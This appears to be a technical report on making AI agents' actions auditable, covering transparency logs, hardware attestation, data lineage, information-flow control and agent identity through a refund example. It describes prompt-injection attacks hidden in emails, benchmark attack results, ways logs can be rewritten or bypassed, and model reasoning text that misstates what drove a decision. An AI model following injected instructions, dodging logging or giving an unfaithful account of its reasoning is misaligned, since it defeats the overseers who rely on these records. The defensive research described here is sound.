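The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has extended Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. Its main document, the IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, is mostly about software, where a statement might list the components of a program. The refund would go through it as follows:

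1. The shop signs the refund record. The result is a signed statement, which names the shop as its issuer and identifies what it is about.
2. The shop sends the statement to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a published set of rules for what it accepts.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof with the service's signature.
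4. The shop gives the statement and receipt to the bank, which can check them offline if it has the service's public key.

The sample receipt in the document comes from a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, like the proof above. If a record is too sensitive to share, the shop can register only its hash. It should add a secret salt before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess the record from its hash, which an append-only log keeps permanently.

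A receipt can also provide independent evidence that a record was written before the action. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail lacks this because the shop itself labels each record as written before or after the action. If the service registered the record at 09:14:08 and the payment provider received the refund at 09:14:09, the record must have existed first, provided that the two clocks agree. This works only if the shop registers records promptly, because it can rewrite them freely before registering them. A shop that registers once a day has up to a day to edit the refund record.

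The architecture requires services to avoid split views but does not cover how well any particular log design prevents them. It also does not require the service to be independent of the issuer. A bank should therefore ask who runs the service and whether outside witnesses cosign its log.

The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard. In late November, its *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed a standard programming interface as being with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication. The steering group that approves standards was due to consider one format for receipts on 17 December. The working group has not adopted any document about AI agents, but 15 of the 39 related drafts on the page have "agent" in their titles. Nearly all 39 are by individuals, and one of the 15 is a notice that its author has abandoned the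 draft.

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, makes the agent's operator the issuer and has an independent "Evidence Custodian" run the transparency service. The custodian must check that the hash chain is intact, the timestamps are in order and the sequence has no gaps. Mih (2026), in *Agent Action Capsules*, defines a record of what an agent did, including blocked actions. *The Checkpointed Local Log*, a draft submitted to the IETF (2026), takes a lighter approach, in which the operator keeps the log and sends only signed tree heads to a witness. This would suit a company that doesn't want its customers' data to leave its systems.

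These drafts compete, so a company that picks a format now may have to convert its records later. Sahu's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) compares at least seven alternatives, including Agent Audit Trail. Some vendors are already issuing receipts. Pico's *AgentLair Now Issues Verifiable Agent Receipts via SCITT* announces them for every agent action on AgentLair, a commercial platform. If the platform also controls the log, a customer needs independent witnesses as well as a receipt to rule out a split view.

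### What hardware can prove about the logger

A transparency log preserves whatever records the shop submits, even if they come from software that is faulty or designed to falsify them. Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which software produced a record. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. The processor also encrypts the TEE's memory.

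Jin, Duan and colleagues used a TEE to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). The same procedure would work for logging software. When the program starts, the TEE computes a hash of its code, known as a measurement. When the program produces an output, the TEE signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the input and output. The signing key traces back to the chip maker or cloud company. To verify the document, an outsider checks the signature, computes the expected measurement from the published source code, and hashes the input and output again. These checks caught all ten of the researchers' attempts to change the filter's code and all 200 attempts to alter the document or the answer.

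If the shop ran its logger this way and the signing key never left the TEE, only the published code could use the key, so the shop could not sign a rewritten refund.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that protects the agents, the model and the log together. It runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough for a whole operating system. A supervisor in protected memory checks each tool call against the user's policy and records both the call and the decision. Omega returns the relevant part of the log with the agent's result, and the user can verify that a genuine copy of Omega produced it.

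In tests on web tasks such as tracking orders, each agent turn in Omega took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way to separate programs. These figures include the slowdown from running the model on a protected graphics processor, so the log accounts for only part of the increase. Attestation adds 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can reuse those results, but attesting each input and output takes about 0.2 seconds more.

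The prototype lacked the hardware barrier that is supposed to keep agents away from the supervisor, so a compromised agent might be able to tamper with the software that writes its log. Bodea and colleagues estimate, probably correctly, that the barrier would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

All of this evidence depends on the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three conditions: a sound TEE, an up-to-date list of expected measurements, and a trustworthy vendor. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests repeating the work on several vendors' hardware so that each outsider can choose which vendors to trust, although a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then leak the confidential data. Omega's design does not cover physical attacks, or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. That is a serious gap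 if the shop owns the server, because the bank distrusts the shop, and the shop can open the case. If the shop rents the server, the bank has to trust the cloud company instead.

A TEE also can't prove what happens outside its own boundary. Jin and colleagues' agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service. Their attested code showed which service it called, and could have verified that service's certificate, but it could not show what happened inside the service. Similarly, an attested log can prove that the payment provider replied "success", but not that the money arrived. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, an individual draft, likewise criticizes current attestation methods for not addressing whether a system performed the action it claims. Proof that a program ran also doesn't show that it worked well. One of the filters that Jin and colleagues tested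 caught only 54% of unsafe content.

### What the bank can and cannot detect

The table applies these techniques to the refund. It assumes that the witnesses are honest and the hardware is sound.

| What happens | Log and keys held by the shop | Outside log with witnesses | Outside log and attested logger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop changes the amount after registering the record | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
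| The shop changes the amount before registering it | Undetected | Undetected | Detected |
| The shop leaves out a refund by the logged agent | Undetected | Undetected | Detected if every tool call must pass through the logger and later records reach the log |
| The shop pays a refund through other software | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
| The customer lied about the broken coffee machine | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |

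The condition in the third row matters because the shop still controls the logger's power and network connection. The shop could let the refund go through and then cut the logger off before the last records reached the outside log. To prevent this, the logger could hold each payment until it had a receipt showing that the attempt was recorded, but every payment would then have to wait for the transparency service.

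According to the IETF architecture, registration proves only that the issuer produced a statement, which may be false, and issuers can choose which statements to submit. The architecture mentions completeness only in the sense of finding every registered statement about a given subject. Emirdag's rule about gaps has a similar limit, since it would expose a missing record between numbers 2 and 4 but not a refund that never received a number. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) states this limit in a heading, "Absence is not a negative claim".

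*Notarized Agents* proposes that the service that receives an agent's request keep the record. The payment provider would sign a receipt for the refund request with its own key, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The shop could not prevent the provider from recording the request. However, the bank would need the owner's help to decrypt the receipt, and the method covers only services that take part.

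A payment provider could enforce logging, as browsers do, by rejecting any refund request without a receipt from an outside log. The log would then include every refund made through that provider, whichever of the shop's programs requested it, but it could still miss customer records the agent read or emails it sent.

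## Tracing data through an agent run: PROV-AGENT and information-flow tracking

If the shop discovers that a customer record was wrong, it needs to find the refunds and replies that depended on that record. A time-ordered log alone cannot show these dependencies. The usual vocabulary for recording them is older than AI agents.

### The refund as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) finished a standard called PROV in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines its data model, which has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as an email or a database record. An activity, such as a database query, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so a PROV agent can be a person or a company as well as a program.

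Relations connect these types. The relation `used` links an activity to an entity it took in, and `wasGeneratedBy` links an entity to the activity that produced it. `wasDerivedFrom` is a stronger relation, meaning that one entity affected the content of another. PROV also has `actedOnBehalfOf`, which could link the support agent to the manager who set its $200 limit.

Here is most of the refund run in these terms. The listing leaves out the first model call, which chose the database query.

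```
database query        used             customer record 77
order details         wasGeneratedBy   database query
model call 2          used             email
model call 2          used             order details
refund request        wasGeneratedBy   model call 2
payment               used             refund request
payment confirmation  wasGeneratedBy   payment
model call 3          used             email
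model call 3          used             order details
model call 3          used             payment confirmation
reply                 wasGeneratedBy   model call 3
```

Suppose the shop later learns that customer record 77 contained the wrong price. To find the affected replies, a program looks up every activity that used record 77, then everything those activities generated, then every activity that used those results, repeating until it finds nothing new. In this run, it reaches the refund request and the reply. If another agent read that reply in the mailbox the next day, the search continues into that agent's run. The program can also trace a suspicious reply back to everything that fed into it.

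The search returns only candidates, because a model call can use record 77 and still produce a reply that reflects nothing in the record. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Use and generation are therefore necessary for derivation but "not sufficient", and PROV does not define what else is required. If the log is complete, the list of candidates still includes every affected reply, so the shop can check a few dozen replies instead of thousands.

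### PROV-AGENT and LMLineage

PROV has no terms for prompts or model calls, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and tool executions and model calls as types of activity. A model call uses a prompt and generates a response. The relation `wasInformedBy` connects a tool execution to the model calls that informed it. The record of each model includes its name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random its output is.

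The researchers, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built this into Flowcept, their open-source software for tracking scientific workflows. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code, and Flowcept records the inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. A wrapper around the connection to the model records prompts and responses. Because the tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, their inputs and outputs already have a defined form.

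Oak Ridge is developing a system in which an AI agent helps control a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next, and another program scores the options. An agent that calls GPT-4o then picks an option. Each decision feeds into the next, so a mistake could spread through thousands of layers. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was not finished, so Souza and colleagues used a workflow that imitates the real one. They demonstrated five queries, including one that traces a decision back to the first sensor reading and one that follows a faulty decision forward.

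The evaluation consists only of those five queries. Souza and colleagues did not measure speed, storage or how many events the software missed. They showed that the graph can express the right questions, but not that its answers are complete.

PROV-AGENT also records links in an ordinary database that its owner can edit. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing agents. It found no tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the tracking systems it compared, including PROV-AGENT. A company could fix this by writing each link into a hash-chained log and registering it with an outside service, as it would any other record.

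*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, from Lenovo, that traces individual sentences. The software runs beside an agent and receives a copy of everything the agent reads and writes. For each sentence the agent produces, it finds the most similar passage in each input document, picks the best match and records a confidence score. It attributes the remaining confidence to the model's own knowledge.

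Hou and colleagues tested it on three models' answers to ten questions in Chinese, with 63 to 70 sentences per model. It identified the right type of source (web page, user's prompt or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of the sentences. Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence identified the right type for only 41% to 57%. A long web page has thousands of sentences and a prompt has two or three, so the page is much more likely to contain a close match by chance.

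At this accuracy, LMLineage could help an engineer decide where to look first, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute. It makes errors, and similar wording does not establish which source the model used. If the customer's email and the order record both mention a $180 coffee machine, a sentence in the reply could match either one.

### What was available and what had an influence

All these systems have difficulty tracing data through the model call. When the model writes the reply, its context (the text it reads before responding) contains the system instructions, the email, the order details and the payment confirmation. The harness can accurately record that the call used all four. But the model combines them in a long series of numerical operations, and no line of code shows which of them determined the wording of the reply.

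Wang and colleagues deal with this by recording how each link came to exist. The harness can log that a model call received the order details. Whether those details changed the outcome depends on what would have happened without them, so someone has to infer it afterwards, for example by running the call again with different data. The agent can also declare a link by citing a source, which Wang and colleagues treat as the weakest kind of link. They warn against reporting one accuracy figure for a graph that mixes logged links with inferred ones.

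They also distinguish between data that influenced an action and data that supports it. A false customer record can cause a refund without justifying it. An investigator can trace influence to find out why the agent paid, but an auditor checking whether it should have paid needs to know what supported the refund.

### Labelling every output with every input

One response is to assume that everything in the context influenced the output. This is the default in information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s that attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as programs process it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents, using two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a model call combines several inputs, the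 output is untrusted if any input was, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the output.

For the refund, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Untrusted | Customer, support team |
| Order details | Trusted | Support team, accounts department |
| Anything the model writes after reading both | Untrusted | Support team |

Software can check these labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two rules it could apply. The first allows consequential actions only when they are based on trusted data, so it would block the refund. The second allows the agent to send information only to people permitted to read it, so it would stop the agent from replying to the customer. The shop could add the customer to the permitted readers of the order details, but those details might include internal notes about the customer.

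Tracing the effects of a wrong record with such labels gives much the same result as the PROV search, since every output after the agent reads record 77 carries that record's label. The labels have the advantage of being available during the run, when software can still block an action.

The problem gets worse as a run continues, because labels accumulate and nothing removes them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues call this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

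The assumption's accuracy for a single call depends on what is in the prompt. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined model calls in programs from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the values inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, so labelling everything would be right for more than 85% of them. But programmers had chosen to include these values. An agent's context also fills up with old tool results that may be irrelevant to the current step, and labelling errors carry over from one step to the next.

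Dividing work among several agents limits how far labels spread, since an agent that never receives a record does not pick up its label. Gregory and colleagues simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without a language model, and counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, sending messages through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. Confining sensitive tools to particular agents also helped. But labels still spread in the best arrangement, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents need a safe way to remove them.

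### Keeping data away from the model that plans

The other response is to keep most of the data out of the main model's context, so that ordinary code moves it and can track it exactly. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does this with two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts particular facts from it. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the security policies.

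A plan for the refund could look like this, with the sources of each value on the right:

```
email = read_email("broken machine")         # customer
order = ask_quarantined("order no.?", email) # customer
row   = look_up_order(order)                 # customer, database
issue_refund(row.payment_id, row.price)      # policy check first
```

If the email contains hidden instructions to pay someone else, the quarantined model might follow them, but it can only put a false value into `order`, not add a second payment to the plan.

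In the third line, the price comes from the shop's own database, but it also carries the customer's tag because an order number from the customer's email selected the row. A policy that only accepts amounts from trusted sources would block this refund. The shop would need an exception, perhaps for orders that it has confirmed belong to the sender.

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan before it sees any data, which makes some tasks difficult. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible. It stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can open a variable, but the model's context then takes on that variable's label, which restricts what the model may do next.

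FIDES can also query an isolated model and restrict its answer to a fixed set of options. For the shop, the model might answer yes or no to whether the email reports damaged goods. The planner can read that answer with little risk because a single yes or no can't contain instructions. A dishonest customer could still write an email that changes a no to a yes, but they could mislead a human employee in the same way.

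Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, plus 36 attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With policy checks, none did, after the researchers removed three cases that the benchmark had counted wrongly. The checks also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent that labels everything, so hiding data was not what made FIDES secure. Hiding data let it complete more tasks under the same checks, as these completion rates without attacks show:

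| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, everything labelled and checked | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES did worse on the travel tasks because many of them are permitted even with untrusted data, and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points.

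In the test that produced the perfect security score, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An organization deploying an agent has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from, and wrongly labeling a field as trusted would let an attack through.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL on newer models, with attacks that a program generated for each defence. It used three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks:

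| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but with it, two of the models failed more than half of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The loss was smaller for GPT-5.4-mini, but so was the potential benefit, because that model resisted most attacks without CaMeL.

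In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons like these are unfair because the unprotected agent completes its tasks without asking anyone, whereas real products ask a person to approve consequential actions. If labels show that an action is safe, nobody needs to approve it. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels and policies. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human help, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

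Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the system keeps only the current label, the lineage record will not show that the data came from an outsider, so the log should keep the original source and the name of whoever endorsed it.

FIDES has gaps as a lineage tool. Costa and colleagues guarantee control over direct flows, in which data moves from one place to another, but not over what someone could infer from the agent's choice of tools. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested this type of influence among 400 scenarios for its own tracking system, NeuroTaint. FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data affected the agent's choices indirectly and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases in which nothing had spread. In the same cases, NeuroTaint missed 3 and raised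 1 false alarm. However, it raised false alarms in all 14 cases in which several sources covered the same topic, compared with 9 for FIDES. A shop whose emails and order records describe the same purchases would face this situation constantly.

Unlike the other methods, CaMeL and FIDES let an auditor recheck the parts of a run that ordinary code handles. With the plan, the tool results and the initial labels, the auditor can run the same code again and check every later label. Uncertainty remains inside each call to the isolated model, where the output still takes on the labels of all its inputs. But such a call may have only one email as its input, which leaves much less to dispute than a context containing the whole session.

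### Estimating which passage mattered

If a mixed context is unavoidable, researchers can try to measure which passages the model relied on. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this problem context attribution. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one passage and recalculates how likely the model is to produce the same response. A large drop suggests the passage mattered. ContextCite removes many combinations of passages and fits a linear model that gives each passage a score.

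Removal fails when the same information appears twice. Suppose the customer's email and a note in the order record both mention the broken machine. Deleting either one changes little, because the model can still read the other, so both might score close to zero. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two copies of a value to the prompt and checking whether each method ranked the original above an unrelated passage. Leave-one-out did so 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

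Methods that measure the effect of very small changes to the input can miss a passage that determined the model's answer, because a small change has almost no effect when the model is almost certain. A model could easily be that certain when it approves a refund.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, instead examines attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes each word. The researchers proved that, for small changes, a passage can affect the output of a standard model only through attention. But a model can attend to a passage without using it, so Sightline is trained on labelled examples to recognise which patterns of attention indicate real use. On the test with duplicated values, it ranked the original correctly at least 99% of the time.

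Sightline's users can choose what share of real links it may miss. With that share set to about 1%, it removed 44% to 66% of the false links that labelling everything would create. In a test on 120 steps from an agent under attack, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy based on the remaining labels still blocked all 34 harmful calls. The analysis takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call.

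Sightline may be particularly useful to outsiders because it can use one model to analyse another's recorded calls. In principle, an auditor with the prompts and outputs could run the analysis without help from the company or its model provider. When Xu and colleagues tested this approach, accuracy changed by between −4 and +3 points. The "closed" models in that test were open ones whose internals the researchers ignored, so results for the largest commercial models could differ.

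These are still estimates. The 1% is an average over calls that resemble the calibration calls, so it can't give certainty about one disputed refund. Sightline also learned from language models' judgments about whether an output visibly reflects an input, made under rules that two of the authors checked on a sample. A shop could reasonably use the scores to decide which replies to review first, but they don't justify deleting the full list of inputs.

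What the model learned in training can also cause errors in attribution. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared attribution scores before and after they trained models on the same material that later appeared in the prompt. After this training, a passage that supports the answer can score close to zero, because the model would give the same answer without it. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the rankings before and after training agreed at only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues also found that none of the four methods they tested could distinguish facts that came from the prompt from facts learned in training.

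### Reasoning text as a record

A model's written reasoning may not accurately explain its decision, since the model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Wang and colleagues classify such text as a declaration by the agent. One of the five PROV-AGENT queries, however, treats it as the missing explanation by looking up "the reasoning behind the decision" in the model's response.

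*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes "thought attribution", which estimates how much each part of a model's written reasoning contributed to its final response, just as context attribution does for documents. This is useful because the answer may not follow from everything the model wrote.

An investigator can therefore learn more from what the reasoning text contains than from what it omits. If the support agent wrote that the email told it to ignore the $200 limit, the investigator has a strong reason to check the email for hidden instructions. If the agent wrote only that the machine was broken and the amount was within the limit, hidden instructions may still have played a part.

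A better test is for the investigator to remove the suspicious sentence or correct the customer record, then run the model call again and see whether the refund changes. This requires the full prompt, the exact model version and its settings, so the shop should keep those even if it also keeps the reasoning. The investigator needs several runs because a model's output can vary, and several substitutions are better than one. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, 84 inputs that had influenced an output appeared to have no effect when the researchers replaced them with one particular value, although another value did change the output.

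If the shop keeps reasoning text, it should label the text as the agent's own account and store it separately from the links the harness observed. The text often repeats names, addresses and other details from the inputs, so it needs the same access limits and deletion rules as the original emails.

### Training data and run-time data

"Data lineage" can also refer to the history of a model's training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of this area, uses "provenance" for where data came from and "lineage" for how it changed over time. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), an example of this research, uses a group of AI agents to read the documentation of datasets for the later stages of training and work out which datasets were built from which others.

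That kind of record describes whole datasets and is finished before anyone uses the version of the model it covers. Run-time lineage describes particular emails and database rows, and it grows with every action the agent takes. Laws about the origin of AI data often concern the first kind. California's training-data law, for example, covers the datasets used to develop a system. The shop couldn't use even complete documentation of those datasets to trace a refund, or its own run-time records to find out what the model was trained on.

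A single sentence in the agent's reply can draw on both run-time data and training data. Suppose the reply states that returns are free for 60 days, but the shop's policy, which was in the context, sets the limit at 30. The run-time graph correctly shows that the model call used the policy. However, the 60 days may have come from another shop's policy in the training data, and the graph has no link to that source.

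## Whose authority the agent used: NIST's agent identity project

Data lineage can connect the $180 refund to an email and an order record, but it cannot identify who allowed the agent to pay. Suppose the shop's payment log has this line:

```
09:14:09  user 4127 issued refund   amount=180.00
```

User 4127 is the support manager, who was in a meeting at the time. The manager had let the agent use their login, so the payment service received what looked like an ordinary request from the manager's account.

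The entry records the correct account but names the wrong actor. If the refund was fraudulent, an investigator would start by questioning a manager who had never heard of the customer. A dishonest manager could also send a refund to a friend and blame the agent. Either way, the log lacks non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that people cannot credibly deny what they did or authorised.

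### Borrowed logins, shared keys and sub-agents

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes lending credentials to agents as a common practice and an old mistake. An agent installed on an employee's computer often runs under that employee's account, so it also acts with credentials that aren't its own.

Other agents use an API key, a long password that one program presents to another. If six of the shop's agents share a key, the payment log identifies only the key. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. The shop also can't cut off one misbehaving agent without replacing the key for all six. For an investigator, though, a borrowed login is worse than a shared key, because it produces a log entry that is precise but false, rather than merely vague, and nobody has a reason to question it.

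Sub-agents add to the problem. If the support agent passes the payment to a refund agent and both use the manager's login, the log cannot show which of them misread $18 as $180.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

### What NIST asks

The blog post is part of a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project and was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April.

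On identification, NIST asks what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that metadata should be fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisations. On delegation, it asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to bind its identity to a human's when a person has to approve something. On auditing and non-repudiation, it asks how agents can "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie those actions back to human authorisation.

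Vendors say NIST requires something close to this, but NIST only asked the public about it. "Tamper-proof" also overstates what a tamper-evident log can do, since such a log can reveal changes but not prevent them. NIST plans for the project to produce a practice guide with an example implementation, which companies could choose to follow.

Booth and colleagues also want to track where prompts and input data came from, so that software can take this into account before an agent acts. They list six standards that the project might use:

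| Standard | Purpose | Possible use in the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connects models to tools and data | Connecting the agent to the payment tool |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 and extensions | Grants limited access through tokens | Permission to issue refunds |
| OpenID Connect | Confirms who has logged in | The manager's identity |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | Gives running programs cryptographic identities | The agent's own identity |
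| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across systems | Removing a retired agent |
| Next Generation Access Control | Applies detailed access rules | Limiting refunds to complaint cases |

None of these is a standard for audit logs, so the list does not directly answer the question about verifiable records. The paper also includes no question about how authority passes from one agent to another. It covers agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources. The shop's support agent would be covered, but a shopping agent that a customer sends to request a refund would not.

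### What has followed

Later in February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), its three pillars are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The NCCoE project fits the third pillar, although its concept paper came out before the initiative.

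The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October. By mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, offered a summary of the comments but still described the draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of AI.)

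Other groups are already writing protocols. Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) compares three proposals for authorising agents, including two independent ones that are both called AAuth. Companies can record delegation now with an older OAuth extension.

### A delegation token for the refund

An OAuth token is a piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what the program is allowed to do. An authorisation server, often the company's login system, issues the tokens and usually signs them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the IETF standard RFC 8693, specifies how a program can trade one token for another.

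They distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the payment service cannot tell the agent from the manager, as with the borrowed login. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as the manager's representative. For the refund, delegation could work like this:

1. The manager logs in and authorises the support agent to issue refunds of up to $200. The agent receives a token that represents the manager.
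2. The agent sends the server this token as the `subject_token`, and a token that proves its own identity as the `actor_token`.
3. The server checks that this agent may act for this manager. The manager's token can name the permitted agent in a field called `may_act`.
4. The server returns a new token, which the agent presents to the payment service.

The new token might contain the following, with the times written in readable form:

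```
iss   shop-login-server
sub   user-4127
act   { sub: support-agent-12 }
aud   payment-service
authorization_details
      { type: refund, max_amount: 200.00 USD }
iat   09:14:08
exp   09:19:08
jti   token-8842
```

The subject field, `sub`, identifies the manager, whose authority the agent is using, and the actor field, `act`, identifies the support agent. The customer appears in neither field because the customer had no authority to approve the payment.

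Jones and colleagues include a `scope` field for permissions, but it holds short labels such as "refund", which are awkward for expressing amounts. The $200 limit therefore uses Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, which NIST mentions as a response to overly broad permissions. The payment service must define and enforce `max_amount`. If it checks refunds only individually, the agent could issue fifty refunds of $199 in the five minutes before the token expires.

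### Adding a second agent

Now suppose the support agent hands the payment to a refund agent. The refund agent sends the server the token it received, along with proof of its own identity, and gets back a token with these changes:

```
sub   user-4127
act   { sub: refund-agent-3,
        act: { sub: support-agent-12 } }
authorization_details
      { type: refund, order: 5512, max_amount: 180.00 USD }
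jti   token-8843
```

The outer actor is the agent now making the request, and the inner one is the agent that acted before it. A third agent would add another layer. The server has also narrowed the permission to one order and $180, which RFC 8693 permits but leaves to the server's policy. Software may support only part of the standard. AuthHero's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, for example, documents a login product that implements one "slice" of it, so a company should test whether its own server preserves the whole chain.

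Under the standard, the payment service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information, but an investigator still needs them because the support agent may have been the one that misread the email.

The chain is complete only if every agent makes the exchange. If the support agent gives its own token to the refund agent, the payment service may accept it and record the wrong agent. This can happen because most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST suggests a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the sender also signs each request with a private key tied to the token. A copied token is then useless without the key, though an agent could still share its key or sign on another's behalf.

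### Which fields belong in the log

To make the refund attributable, the shop should copy these fields into its record:

| Field | Value for the refund | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | user-4127 | Whose authority the agents used |
| `act`, including every inner actor | refund-agent-3, support-agent-12 | Which agents took part, and in what order |
| `iss` and `jti` | shop-login-server, token-8843 | Which server issued the token, and which token it was |
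| `aud` and `authorization_details` (or `scope`) | Payment service, order 5512, up to $180 | What the agent was allowed to do, and where |
| `iat` and `exp` | Times of issue and expiry | Whether the token was valid at 09:14:09 |
| `cnf`, if the token has it | Fingerprint of the agent's key | Which key had to sign the request |
| An identifier for the original grant | The manager's authorisation | When and how the manager set the $200 limit |

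RFC 8693 does not define the last field, so it is an addition. Agent Audit Trail, the hash-chained format described earlier, requires only one of these fields, the agent's identifier, so the shop would have to add the others. With these fields, the misleading entry becomes "refund-agent-3 issued the refund for support-agent-12, under the authority of user 4127".

The log should not contain a working token. NIST lists logs among the places where companies leave credentials unprotected. The shop can record the fields and a hash immediately, then archive the signed token once it has expired. An outsider could later check the server's signature on it if the shop also keeps the server's old public keys.

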